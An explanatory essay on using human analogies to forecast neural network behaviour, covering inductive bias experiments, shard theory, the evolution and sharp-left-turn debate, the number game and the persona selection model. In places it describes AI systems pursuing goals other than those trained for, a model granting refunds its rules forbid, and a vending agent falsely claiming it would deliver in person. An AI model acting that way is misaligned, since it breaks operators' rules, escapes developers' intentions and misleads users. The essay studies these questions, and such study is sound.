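# Using human analogies to predict trained neural networks

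## What it means to predict a network from human behaviour

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Its makers can read every number inside it and still not know what it will do in a case they have never tried, so they have to guess, as do the people who use or regulate it. One common way to guess is by human analogy, which means asking what a person would do in the network's place, or what a person would have learned from the same training, and expecting the same of the network.

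Critics call predicting a network from human behaviour anthropomorphism, usually meaning that it is a mistake. Defenders point out that people seem the natural comparison because the largest networks learn from human writing and already do a lot of human work. Each side can be right about different networks and behaviours. To tell which is right in a given case, one needs to know something about how training works and how much of a network's behaviour it leaves undetermined.

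### How a network gets its behaviour

A network consists of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. In training, an algorithm repeatedly measures how far the network's output falls short of what its developers want and adjusts the weights a little to shrink the gap. Nobody sets the weights by hand or writes down the rule the network ends up computing.

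The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how large language models, the networks behind chatbots and AI agents, are trained in stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, which learns to predict how a text continues. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue a legal brief or a love letter but has no settled habit of answering questions. Developers instil that habit in post-training, where they train the model further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) and use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rates the model's outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs.

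Reinforcement learning matters for the human analogy because it needs no example to copy. Pre-training makes the network's output more like its training text, most of which people wrote, whereas reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, even if no person would have produced them.

Training is useful only if the network does something sensible with new cases. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) starts from a standard definition of generalisation as the transfer of knowledge or skills from specific instances to new contexts. For a forecaster, generalisation is how a learner behaves on cases it was not trained on. The main mathematical theories of it assume that the new cases and the training cases are drawn at random from the same source. A case unlike the training cases is out of distribution, as a night-time photograph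 is for a network trained only on daylight photographs. Ilievski and colleagues note that there are no general theoretical guarantees for such cases. These are also the cases in which people most want a forecast, and in which a human analogy is most tempting because the network has no track record on them.

### Why the training data does not settle the matter

The analogy has to fill a larger gap than it appears to. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a toy problem. A learner has to work out a function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. It has observed that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8, and 11 goes to 11, and it has to predict what 0 goes to.

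Nearly everyone says 0, because the function seems to return its input unchanged. But the function

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

with the result wrapped around at 19 the way a clock wraps around at 12, fits all three observations just as well, since the added product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11. At 0 it gives 9. Nor are these the only two candidates. With $n$ possible inputs, $k$ possible outputs and $m$ observations, exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data. That is $19^{16}$ in this case, about 288 quintillion, and they divide evenly among the nineteen possible answers for 0. A learner with no preference among functions would have no reason to favour any answer over another.

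So every learner that generalises has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it settle on one pattern rather than another that fits its training data equally well. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, define inductive bias by its effects, as the functions that a learning algorithm tends to learn when it extrapolates from limited data. A learner cannot get its bias from experience alone, because choosing a bias that worked on earlier problems is itself learning, and the same counting argument applies to it.

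The feeling that 0 is the obvious answer and 9 a perverse one comes from the reader's own inductive bias. Which function is simpler depends on the language used to describe them, as Ebtekar and colleagues stress, and a rule that takes few words in English may take a great many weights in a network. Someone who predicts that a network will pick the simple rule, without checking what is simple for that network, has unknowingly drawn a human analogy.

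An experiment with brackets shows the same freedom in real networks. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to sort strings of brackets into true and false. They chose the training strings so that two rules would sort them identically. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each opening bracket to come before its closing partner. Every network sorted new strings of the same kind with at least 99% accuracy. The researchers then tested the networks on strings that the two rules sort differently, such as a closing bracket followed by an opening one.

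Most of the networks followed one rule or the other, forming distinct clusters. A small third group used only the first bracket on these strings. They did not use this shortcut on ordinary strings, where it could not have got them to 99%. Networks with a single layer never learned nesting. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on their settings and on the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, pushed two-layer networks towards nesting and one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting, although many people would expect it to favour whichever rule is simpler.

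A forecast based on a human analogy depends on which person the forecaster has in mind. Someone who remembers brackets from school arithmetic would probably see the strings as nested, while someone who had never seen a bracket might just count. A forecast based on the first person is wrong for every one-layer network in the experiment.

The same thing happens with English grammar. To turn "the dog that can bark will run" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "can", and produces nonsense, though the two rules give the same result on short sentences. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained language models on data that did not rule out either one. When the data mostly favoured the main-clause rule, most six-layer models scored 100% on the sentences that tell the rules apart and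 a few scored 0%, though only the random seed differed. Three-layer models clustered around 70%. These models were all tiny. In a large model, pre-training has already shaped the bias it brings to any new task, possibly making it much closer to a person's. Checking this requires testing the model, because it can't be determined from the new task's training data.

### The argument in three premises

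Written out in full, a human analogy runs like this:

1. A person would do B in this situation. (The human-prediction premise.)
2. The network is like a person in whatever settles whether B happens. (The resemblance premise.)
3. The situation is as ordinary, or as strange, for the network as for the person. (The familiarity premise.)

So the network will do B.

Suppose a shop replaces its complaints clerk with a language model, and the owner wonders whether customers with sad stories will persuade it to give refunds that the rules forbid. The owner reasons that a clerk would sometimes give in, so the model will too. The human-prediction premise is the claim about clerks, which may be wrong. Problems with the resemblance premise are harder to see. Perhaps clerks give in because an angry person across the counter is unpleasant, and hold firm because they fear the manager. If so, a model that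 feels neither discomfort nor fear might still give in, but the clerk's behaviour would be no reason to expect it. Now suppose a customer pastes the same plea into the chat four hundred times. No clerk has dealt with that, and the model may or may not have met something like it in training, so the familiarity premise is doubtful even if the other two hold.

The resemblance premise requires a network to be like a person only in the respect that determines B, so the two can differ in nearly every other way. A model may write with perfect warmth and still lack what made the clerk relent. The familiarity premise needs separate treatment because two learners can work on the same principles but have such different histories that a routine message for one is highly unexpected for the other.

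A conclusion can also be true when a premise is false, because the network may reach B in a different way. The owner's forecast was then correct, but that gives little reason to trust the next one.

### Three uses of the analogy

People use human analogies to make different kinds of predictions about neural networks. Some are about what a trained system will do. For example, someone might predict that an AI agent that keeps a company's accounts will tell someone if it finds fraud, because a human bookkeeper usually would. Others are about what a network will learn from given training. An actor who plays a rude character on stage is still polite at home, so someone might predict that a network fine-tuned to be rude under one prompt will stay polite under others. Others are about where a system will succeed or fail. Anyone who can predict a planet's orbit can say which way gravity pulls it,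 so someone might predict that a network that predicts orbits can too.

The bookkeeper forecast assumes that the network resembles people in the dispositions training has already produced, while the actor forecast assumes a resemblance in inductive bias. The evidence for the second assumption is mixed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, covering four behaviours and fifteen training contexts, and found that a behaviour sometimes stayed in the context where the model learned it and sometimes spread to others. In their account, the outcome depends on whether training altered a persona (a character that the model can simulate) shared by many contexts or one local to a single context. Knowing how an actor behaves at home in the evening is little help in working out which kind of persona the training altered.

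The orbit forecast depends on abilities occurring together in a network as they do in a person, and Vafa and colleagues tested almost exactly that. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. Then they fine-tuned it on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its path. A learner that understood Newton's mechanics would have needed little more than these examples to predict the forces well. The network predicted them poorly, and the law of gravity implied by its predictions looked nothing like Newton's and changed depending on which subset of the data was used.

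That looks like a failure of the resemblance premise, but the human-prediction premise was weak too. People can also describe orbits accurately without being able to explain them by a force. Kepler did so with great accuracy from geometric patterns, long before Newton supplied the explanation. A forecaster who had thought of Kepler instead of a modern physics student would have been less surprised.

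### People as one comparison among several

A forecaster could also compare a future network with things other than people. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) reasoned that larger networks keep acquiring abilities nobody designed, so extending present trends alone will miss things. He discussed at length three "anchors", or classes of things broadly like future systems that a forecaster can reason from. Current machine learning is the obvious anchor, but it misses the new abilities. Using the human anchor, a forecaster looks for things that people do well and current systems do badly, and expects future systems to catch up. Steinhardt worried that reasoning from people is intuitively very persuasive but has at best a mixed record. The third anchor is thought experiments, particularly imagining what the system would do if it were a perfect optimiser. This ignores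 most of what researchers know about actual networks, but Steinhardt valued it because it goes wrong in different places from the other two.

In a later post he put rough weights on these anchors and several more. He gave current machine learning 4, complex systems (a broad class that includes brains, economies and ecosystems) 3, and thought experiments 2. Evolution got 0.5, the economy 0.4, and humans 0.3, which is less than 3% of the total. Corporations and biological systems got 0.2 each, and non-human animals got 0.1. He added that the weights he would actually use depend on the question.

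Steinhardt explained the low figure in the comments. One reader had called the fear of anthropomorphising AI a blind spot, arguing that a thinking machine belongs in a class with humans and almost nothing else, and that people who expected AI to be brain-like had predicted the success of neural networks better than those who did not. Steinhardt replied that humans are a reference class with only one data point, while complex systems provide many. He also suspected that intuitions about people already influence how everyone thinks about intelligent agents, so most forecasters give the human comparison too much weight by default.

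The objection works well against arguments that count cases. If the aim is to estimate a base rate, such as the share of capable learners that come to seek status, then humanity is only one case, because all seven or eight billion people share a single evolutionary history and brain design. The objection is weaker against arguments about causes. Toxicologists learn about people from rats, another single species, because they have grounds for thinking that livers work alike in both. The human analogy can be an argument of this kind, in which case it depends entirely on the resemblance premise. The variety among people also helps somewhat. Another commenter in the same thread proposed checking whether an argument from human nature that holds for most people fails for psychopaths or people with autism. If it does, it probably depends on a particular human mechanism that a network may not have.

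A different complaint was that weights of this kind have no definite meaning. One reader wrote that future systems will be like people in some ways and unlike them in others, and that a single number for "humans" may make a forecaster worse at judging both the similarities and the differences. Steinhardt defended the weights by arguing that people already hold strong views about them without saying so, and that numbers make the disagreement explicit. The complaint still seems right for anyone making a particular forecast. The figure of 0.3 also reflects when it was chosen. Steinhardt published the anchors in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, when few people had used a network trained to act as a helpful assistant.

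Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, argued that people should mostly stop basing arguments about AI on analogies and make detailed arguments about the systems themselves instead. His main complaint was that people choose analogies selectively. Writers who worry about AI readily point out the flaws in comparing it to a person, a toaster or Google Maps, but then compare it themselves to a chimpanzee raised by humans, which is charming when young and may maul its keeper when grown. Barnett asked why they chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever, since either animal shows only what is possible, not what is likely. He thought an analogy could support a claim about likelihood only if someone had examined all the relevant members of the class, not just the vivid ones.

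Chris Leong, replying under Barnett's post, saw nothing inconsistent in rejecting some analogies and keeping others, since nobody accepts them all. David Manheim replied that Barnett's alternative also had to rest on informal judgement, because the systems in dispute did not exist yet and no one had a working theory of how they would think. Barnett had called his own expectations a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim described that as "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", and thought that hiding the comparison made it worse. His criticism has some merit, because Barnett expected future systems to share many human concepts as a result of learning from human data, which assumes that they will resemble humans in this respect.

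Even if some comparison is unavoidable, a particular one may still be bad. Leong advised offering a second plausible analogy and explaining why the system is closer to one than to the other. This guards against the worst of the selection Barnett complained about, but it does not settle how much even a well-chosen analogy should change a forecast.

### When an analogy counts as evidence

Probability theory has a definite answer to that. Write the forecaster's opinion as odds, the chance that the network will do B against the chance that it will not. On learning that people do B, the forecaster should multiply those odds by a ratio:

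$$\frac{P(\text{people do B} \mid \text{the network will do B})}{P(\text{people do B} \mid \text{the network will not do B})}$$

The probabilities are taken over situations like the one in question. The human fact supports the forecast if the ratio is above 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the fact provides no evidence about the forecast, however well established it is.

All the numbers in the following table are invented. In each row the forecaster starts undecided, at even odds.

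| How people and network are related (invented) | People do B, when the network will | People do B, when the network will not | Ratio | Chance of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People track the network well | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| People do B more or less regardless | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% |
| People track it slightly | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| People tend to do the opposite | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 33% |

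In the second row, the forecaster can be almost certain that a person would do B, more certain than in any other row, and still have learned nothing about the network. Confidence in the human-prediction premise is easily mistaken for confidence in the conclusion. The odds move because of the gap between the two columns of percentages, which depends on the resemblance and familiarity premises. In practice, the forecaster has usually guessed what people would do without watching them do it, which narrows the gap further.

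A list of behaviours that people and language models share cannot show how wide the gap is, because it fills in only the first column of percentages. Filling in the second column requires cases in which the network did not do B, with a record of what people did in them. The orbit experiment is one such case, since the network did not produce the right forces. It raises the second column's percentage if we compare the network with physics students, who can work out the forces, but lowers it if we compare the network with Kepler, who could not.

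## Do networks learn as people do?

A list of behaviours that people and networks share gives the resemblance premise little support, but a shared cause could give it much more. If networks acquire their habits by roughly the same process as people, then knowing what a person would learn from some training gives us reason to expect a network to learn it too.

The people who have made this argument most forcefully work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. They mostly cared about values, while other researchers have run controlled comparisons of people and networks on simpler things, such as number patterns. Both lines of work bear on the same premise.

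### People as the one working example

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, argued in 2022 that their field spent too much time on idealised machines. One standard exercise asked how to specify a machine that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, and the proposed answers started from AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Turner and Pope pointed out that some people already love diamonds, so some chain of causes must lead from a newborn's brain to that love, even if nobody can describe it yet. Nothing guarantees that such a chain exists for AIXI.

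Turner and Pope wanted to know which rewards a person must receive, and which concepts the person must already have, before a value forms. Because their argument is about these causes, Steinhardt's objection that humanity is only one data point does little to weaken it.

The overview *Shard Theory* describes shard theory as a research programme on how the rewards a learner receives relate to the values it ends up with, in both people and reinforcement-learning models. The theory assumes that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out with more or less random fine wiring and learns both by predicting its own inputs and by reinforcement. When a baby tastes juice, the sugar sets off a reward that strengthens whatever the brain was doing just before, so the baby reaches for juice the next time it sees some. A "shard" is a bundle of such habits that a particular context sets off, and an adult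 has a great many shards, which compete to shape the adult's plans. The resulting values concern juice, friends or family, and not the reward signal itself. For example, most people would refuse to press a button that gave them bliss but killed someone they loved.

The parallel with a language model is easy to see, since pre-training and reinforcement learning play the same two parts there.

Critics disputed the assumption that the cortex starts out blank, because twin studies and genetic predictors show that genes account for part of the variation in people's biases. Turner replied that mathematical ability is also heritable, though evolution can't plausibly have hard-coded algebra. Genes might instead set how readily different brain regions learn. This is a fair answer, but it implies that natural selection has tuned the human learning process, and so its inductive bias, in ways that no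 developer has copied.

Others doubted that the causes of human kindness would carry over to networks. They argued that people have roughly equal power, and that someone who had always been able to crush any opponent might not have learned to care about others. Defenders replied that parents love their helpless children and that some people care deeply about animals. They also noted that people vary widely in kindness. Picking the kindest person out of a thousand takes only about ten successive halvings of the group ($2^{10} = 1024$), and defenders took so large a difference from so little selection as a sign that developers could push the trait further. But variation among ordinary people doesn't show whether kindness would hold up in a mind with far more power than any person has had.

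### Natural selection, breeding or a single lifetime

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training with evolution instead. Natural selection favoured the spread of an organism's genes, yet it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. They expect that developers using gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, will likewise train for one thing and get a system that pursues another as soon as it has new options.

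This comparison treats natural selection as the optimiser, reproductive success as the objective, and the human being as the trained product. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objected that it matches the wrong parts. (The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly outrun the methods that kept it safe.) He considered a single generation of animals, which take many billions of learning steps between them over their lives. When they die, everything they learned is lost, and the balance of inherited traits shifts slightly because some left more offspring than others. Natural selection adjusts only the genome, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce a network's behaviour. The genome contains very little behaviour and mostly sets up a learner and the rewards that will train it.

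If Pope is right, contraception is a poor example of training that fails to generalise. A modern woman on the pill has a new brain that learned from scratch in modern surroundings, not an ancestral brain meeting a new case. Her brain also never received a reward for reproductive success itself. That success shows up in later generations, too late to reinforce anything she did, so evolution produced brains that reward things that tended to lead to it. Developers can directly reward the outcome they care about, at least when they can measure it.

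Training can also be compared to selective breeding, which is evolution guided by someone's choices. Breeders decided which wolves, and later which dogs, had offspring, and they controlled the environment in which the animals had to do well. Developers likewise choose the training text and how the network is scored. In a human lifetime, nobody chooses what a person's brain finds rewarding, and it can reward bullying or cheating as well as kindness. Breeding differs from training in that a breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent computes a specific correction for every weight.

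| Comparison | Optimiser | Objective | What the optimiser adjusts | What learns the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Differences in survival and reproduction | Spread of genes | Genome | A brain, afresh in each generation |
| Selective breeding | A breeder who picks the parents | Traits the breeder wants | Genome | A brain, in surroundings the breeder controls |
| A human lifetime | The brain's learning rule | Better predictions, innate rewards | Connections between neurons | The same brain |
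| Network training | Gradient descent | Better predictions, scores that developers choose | Weights | The same network |

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* rejects Pope's sweeping conclusion. It argues that knowing exactly why one episode in human history happened does not make evolution worthless as evidence about everything else, and that by Pope's standard we would have to reject almost every argument from comparable cases. Another critic argued that the details of the optimiser don't matter. When training data is complicated, many patterns fit it and most of them go wrong out of distribution, so a bad outcome is likely unless the learner's inductive bias happens to be good. Evolution would then be one example of a general danger. This is the counting argument from the function on nineteen numbers, and we can't tell from the count which bias gradient descent has.

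*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes the example, arguing that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that humanity has been a spectacular success by evolution's measure. That seems right biologically, if success is measured by population so far. But it doesn't settle what people will do with the next few centuries of technology, which was Yudkowsky and Soares's real concern.

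For predicting what a network will learn from given training, the human lifetime is the closest of the three comparisons, because in both cases the optimiser directly changes the system that behaves. But this doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion. Even according to shard theory, people end up valuing things other than their reward, so the lifetime comparison also predicts a gap between what developers score and what a system comes to pursue. The dispute is then about the size and direction of that gap.

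### Drives that people are born with

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, also prefers human learning to evolution as a comparison, but he finds its implications more worrying. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his view of the brain as two interacting systems. A learning subsystem starts out much like an untrained network and learns from experience. A steering subsystem, mostly hardwired, provides the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape what the learning subsystem learns.

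Byrnes traces much of human decency to the steering subsystem. He thinks that compassion and the wish for approval develop from innate rewards, and that these rewards depend on fairly crude triggers, such as detecting eye contact or a human voice. The triggers have to be crude because the genome cannot refer to a thought like "my sister is proud of me", since each brain forms that concept in its own wiring.

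Byrnes's objection to careless human analogies follows from this. He disagreed with someone who argued that a sufficiently thoughtful AI would work out for itself that honour is good and cruelty is bad. A person might well reach that conclusion by reflection, but on Byrnes's account the person consults social drives while reflecting. Some sociopaths understand honour very well but aren't motivated by it, and the same could be true of a network without those drives. The refund clerk's discomfort in front of an angry customer is the sort of feeling a steering subsystem supplies.

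Most of Byrnes's work is about a hypothetical future AI that learns the way the brain does, with any reward its developers choose to write. Language models also learn from human writing, which might make up for some missing drives. But his warning that copying the drives would not be enough still applies widely, because people's drives operate in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed.

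One of Byrnes's critics replied that innate circuitry explains less than he supposes. Any capable learner needs a general motive to explore and gain influence over its surroundings, and the critic thought this motive, plus culture, accounts for most of what people do. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an essay that by its own description runs well ahead of the science, goes further. It describes human values as mainly concepts that people learn through language, which low-level rewards then tie to behaviour. Turner replied that the genome doesn't specify who a person's family is, yet crude rewards reliably lead people to love their families. If so, the exact list of drives matters less than how learning builds on them.

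These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. The same critic accepted that anger and empathy have innate parts, and that someone could build a competent learner without either. The essay's account still relies on low-level rewards to make a concept matter to the learner. So human analogies give better support for predicting that a network will acquire a concept than for predicting that the concept will motivate it to act. Predictions about guilt, loyalty or embarrassment need a separate argument that something in training replaced the innate drive.

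### Other differences in how they learn

Networks learn from far more data than people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts pre-training at billions or trillions of examples. Someone who took in 100,000 words a day, far more than most people do, would need about 27,000 years to get through a trillion words. People make up some of the difference with other experience, such as sight and touch, but a network can pick up patterns from text that no person has had time to notice.

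Networks and people also correct their mistakes differently. After an error, training adjusts every weight in a network in proportion to how much that weight contributed. Nobody knows the brain's rule in as much detail, but it seems to depend partly on neurons strengthening their connections when they fire together. Thalmann and Schulz (2025), reviewing how people and machines generalise, describe how this difference shows up in behaviour. People guess which features of a task matter and learn about those. When the experimenter changes which features matter, people have trouble giving up the old ones. A network can assign the error to the relevant features at once, and can do so for far more features than a person could attend to.

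A network that only has to label photographs may learn to recognise cows by the green field behind them, which Thalmann and Schulz give as an example of getting the right answer for an unhuman reason. A child sees a cow from several sides, perhaps touches it, and hears people talk about it while doing other things. Because people have bodies, they do many different tasks with the same object, and a shortcut that works for one task will usually fail at another.

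People also keep learning throughout their lives, whereas developers usually fix a language model's weights before release. The model can still use information in the current conversation, so it is unclear which process to compare with human learning. Pope compares a human lifetime with the training run. Others compare it with what happens inside a model as it reads a prompt, which would make training more like evolution. A forecaster can be right about one kind of learning and wrong about the other, and the experiments that follow do not all test the same kind.

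### The number game

Psychologists use the number game to study how people generalise from a few examples. A participant sees some numbers from 1 to 100 that belong to a hidden concept and judges whether other numbers belong too. In the human data that *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) uses, people who have seen only 16 rate 64 as about 50% likely to belong. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are almost certain that the other powers of two belong, give 24 some chance, and give 23 practically none.

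A Bayesian model, which weighs possible concepts by how probable they are, reproduces this pattern well. It gives each concept $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$, its plausibility before any examples, and updates it on the examples $X$:

$$P(h \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(X \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The model assumes that the examples are random draws from the concept. If a concept contains $|h|$ numbers and all $n$ examples fit it, then $P(X \mid h) = 1/|h|^n$, so each example shifts the odds further towards the smaller concepts that fit. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and six powers of two from 2 to 64. Seeing 16 favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50 to 6, or about 8 to 1. Seeing four powers of two raises the ratio to roughly 4,800 to 1. To judge a new number, the model averages over all the concepts, weighting each by its probability.

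In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-mini 255 sets of examples, asked it about every number from 1 to 100 for each set, and repeated the whole exercise ten times. They compared its answers with an existing set of human answers, which had at least nine people per judgement. Their Bayesian model included both mathematical rules, such as multiples of 5, and intervals, such as 20 to 30. The intervals capture the sense that 11 is more like 10 than 15 is.

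After seeing a single number, people also accepted some of its neighbours and some numbers that shared a rule with it, while o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen. With two examples close together, people again favoured nearby numbers, much more than o1-mini did. With four examples, o1-mini's answers fitted the Bayesian model about as well as people's did.

Bazigaran and Sohn then changed the Bayesian model one part at a time to see which version came closest to each. They measured distance on a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1.

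| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with equal preference for rules and intervals | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Preference for rules fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Ignores the size of a concept | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable concept | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ignores priors, uses the concept that best explains the examples | 0.66 | 0.42 |

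The last row is the worst for people and the best for o1-mini, and it explains the failure with single examples. The concept that best explains seeing 43 is the one containing only 43. To generalize beyond 43, a learner needs some prior sense of which concepts are likely.

The fitted preference for rules was 1, the maximum, for o1-mini and 0.9 for people. Both rely heavily on rules, so the difference in how many examples each needs looks more important. The experiment is limited because it tested learning within a prompt, with instructions to answer yes or no directly, on a small model that much stronger ones have since surpassed. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B showed even less structure, so language models don't all play the same way. Still, the result shows that a model can be trained on an enormous amount of human mathematics without sharing human hunches about numbers.

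### When people are the odd ones out

Thalmann and Schulz collect cases in which people generalise badly in a consistent direction, so human generalisation should not be treated as the sensible standard from which networks depart. People prefer simple rules even where they don't work. They learn straight-line relationships faster than curved ones and tend to approximate a curve with a line. They can improve enormously at a memory exercise and show no gain on a very similar one.

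In the most telling case, experimenters trained rats and people to sort stimuli that varied along two dimensions. A rule about one dimension was enough for some categories, while others required combining both dimensions in a way that no simple rule captures. With enough training, both species learned both tasks equally well. On new stimuli, the rats performed as well as before on both tasks, but people did much worse on the categories without a simple rule. In another study with a similar task, about a third of the participants relied on a rule although it was clearly the wrong approach.

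Rats and people generalised differently even though they had the same training and reached the same performance on it. This makes it harder to infer shared generalisation from shared principles of learning. Rats and people are both mammals, and their brains have far more in common with each other than with a transformer. If they can still have different inductive biases, the loose resemblance between reinforcement learning in brains and in networks is even weaker grounds for expecting people and networks to generalise alike.

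Thalmann and Schulz nevertheless conclude that AI systems use the same broad mechanisms as people: simple rules, similarity to past examples and abstract rules. The systems differ from people in how they extract patterns and apply them to new objects, which often makes them better than people and sometimes worse. Both findings can be true. Knowing that two learners each use rules and similarity doesn't tell you which one will prevail in a particular case, which is usually what a forecaster needs to predict.

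### Whether the differences shrink

The human analogy may work better for more capable networks. The learning process may matter less as learners improve, because they are all modelling the same world. Some alignment researchers expect capable learners to arrive at similar "natural abstractions", concepts that any good learner would find useful. If they are right, networks and brains would converge on similar representations, the internal patterns of activity that stand for things such as chairs or faces.

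In vision, researchers can check this directly by comparing networks with recordings from neurons. Harvard SEAS's *Evaluating how brains generalize* describes a study in which a team led by Spandan Madan at Harvard showed thousands of images to seven macaque monkeys over 109 sessions and collected about 300,000 pairs of images and neural responses. The team fitted a linear formula to predict the firing rates of neurons in a part of the visual cortex that responds to objects, using features computed by already-trained image networks. The predictions were good for familiar kinds of image, but only about 20% as good when the team altered properties such as contrast, hue or saturation.

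A good match on ordinary images therefore didn't mean that the network and the brain were computing the same thing. The networks' features aren't necessarily wrong, because the failure might lie partly in the linear formula, which the team fitted on a limited range of images. But the correspondence was weakest out of distribution, so a forecaster faces much the same practical problem either way.

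Behavioural evidence is broader and more current. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments test everyday reasoning about causes, blame, other minds and physical objects, and their questions often have no correct answer. They scored each model by $R^2$, the share of the variation in people's average answers that the model's average answers account for, where 1 is a perfect match.

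| Kind of experiment | Best model | One half of the people against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The second column of figures includes a standard correction for the smaller size of each half. Noise in the experiments doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of them with 521 new participants, agreement between the new and original answers averaged 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

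There is some support here for convergence. Among models with published weights, larger ones matched people better on all three kinds of experiment, with a correlation of 0.81 on text. The mismatch doesn't seem to come from models reasoning better than people. In the eleven experiments with reported accuracy, Gemini scored 0.73 and people 0.79, a difference small enough to be chance. Gemini also resembled people more closely where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. But eleven experiments is a small sample, and the collection deliberately favours tasks that people do well. Over the same two years, the models improved much faster at mathematics and coding than at matching people, so a rise in general ability is a poor guide to how humanlike a model's judgements have become.

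The averages also hide variation between experiments, which matters more for individual forecasts. Gemini matched people almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others on the same topic, sometimes within a single paper. If a model reasons about blame much as people do in one scenario, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will do so in the next, unless the two scenarios share whatever produced the match.

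## Networks trained on human writing

The second argument for the resemblance premise is that a language model might come to behave like a person because pre-training fits it to human writing, which depends on what people want, know and feel. This could happen even if, as the number game suggests, the model does not learn like a person. Similarly, a flight simulator has no wings but handles much like an aeroplane because its makers fitted it to records of how aeroplanes behave.

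The argument is also a reply to Byrnes's point about missing drives. A model that handles complaints may feel no discomfort, but its training text describes many clerks who felt it and then gave in. A network that predicts such clerks well can give in too.

### The network and the character it plays

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named this idea and collected the evidence for it in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one of their examples, a base model completes a story in which Linda wants a job reference from her former colleague David, who secretly wants the same job. To complete it sensibly, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. They argue that pre-training leaves a network able to simulate many such characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that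 post-training then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, into the character users talk to.

Even a base model can play a crude assistant if its input looks like the transcript of a helpful conversation. Marks and colleagues mention a prompt made of fourteen such conversations. They think post-training changes the Assistant's temperament, preferences and beliefs, but that the network remains something like an author and the Assistant its character.

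The claim of resemblance therefore applies only to the character. The system that produces the character may or may not be like a person. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the idea, compares the character to Hamlet, whose psychology we can discuss although he isn't real.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is older than its name, and list Jacob Andreas (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) and Byrnes among its forerunners. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes the older "simulator" picture as a base model averaging over the characters who might be producing the text, some much likelier than others. The persona selection model adds a claim about how post-training changes that average.

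*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as whatever stays the same across documents by one speaker, such as traits, values and style. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends without changing persona, because persona and situation together predict the behaviour. The paper also describes the Assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers. Such a patchwork could combine traits that seldom occur together in one person, which would make it harder to predict one trait from another.

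Some of what AI assistants write is hard to explain unless they are imitating people. A Claude model explaining why people crave sugar wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another, which was running a vending business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie, a claim no developer would have rewarded on purpose.

### What sort of character would say that?

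The persona selection model also applies to training. Suppose developers train a network to give reply $y$ to prompt $x$. Marks and colleagues ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They predict that the training will make the Assistant more like that character.

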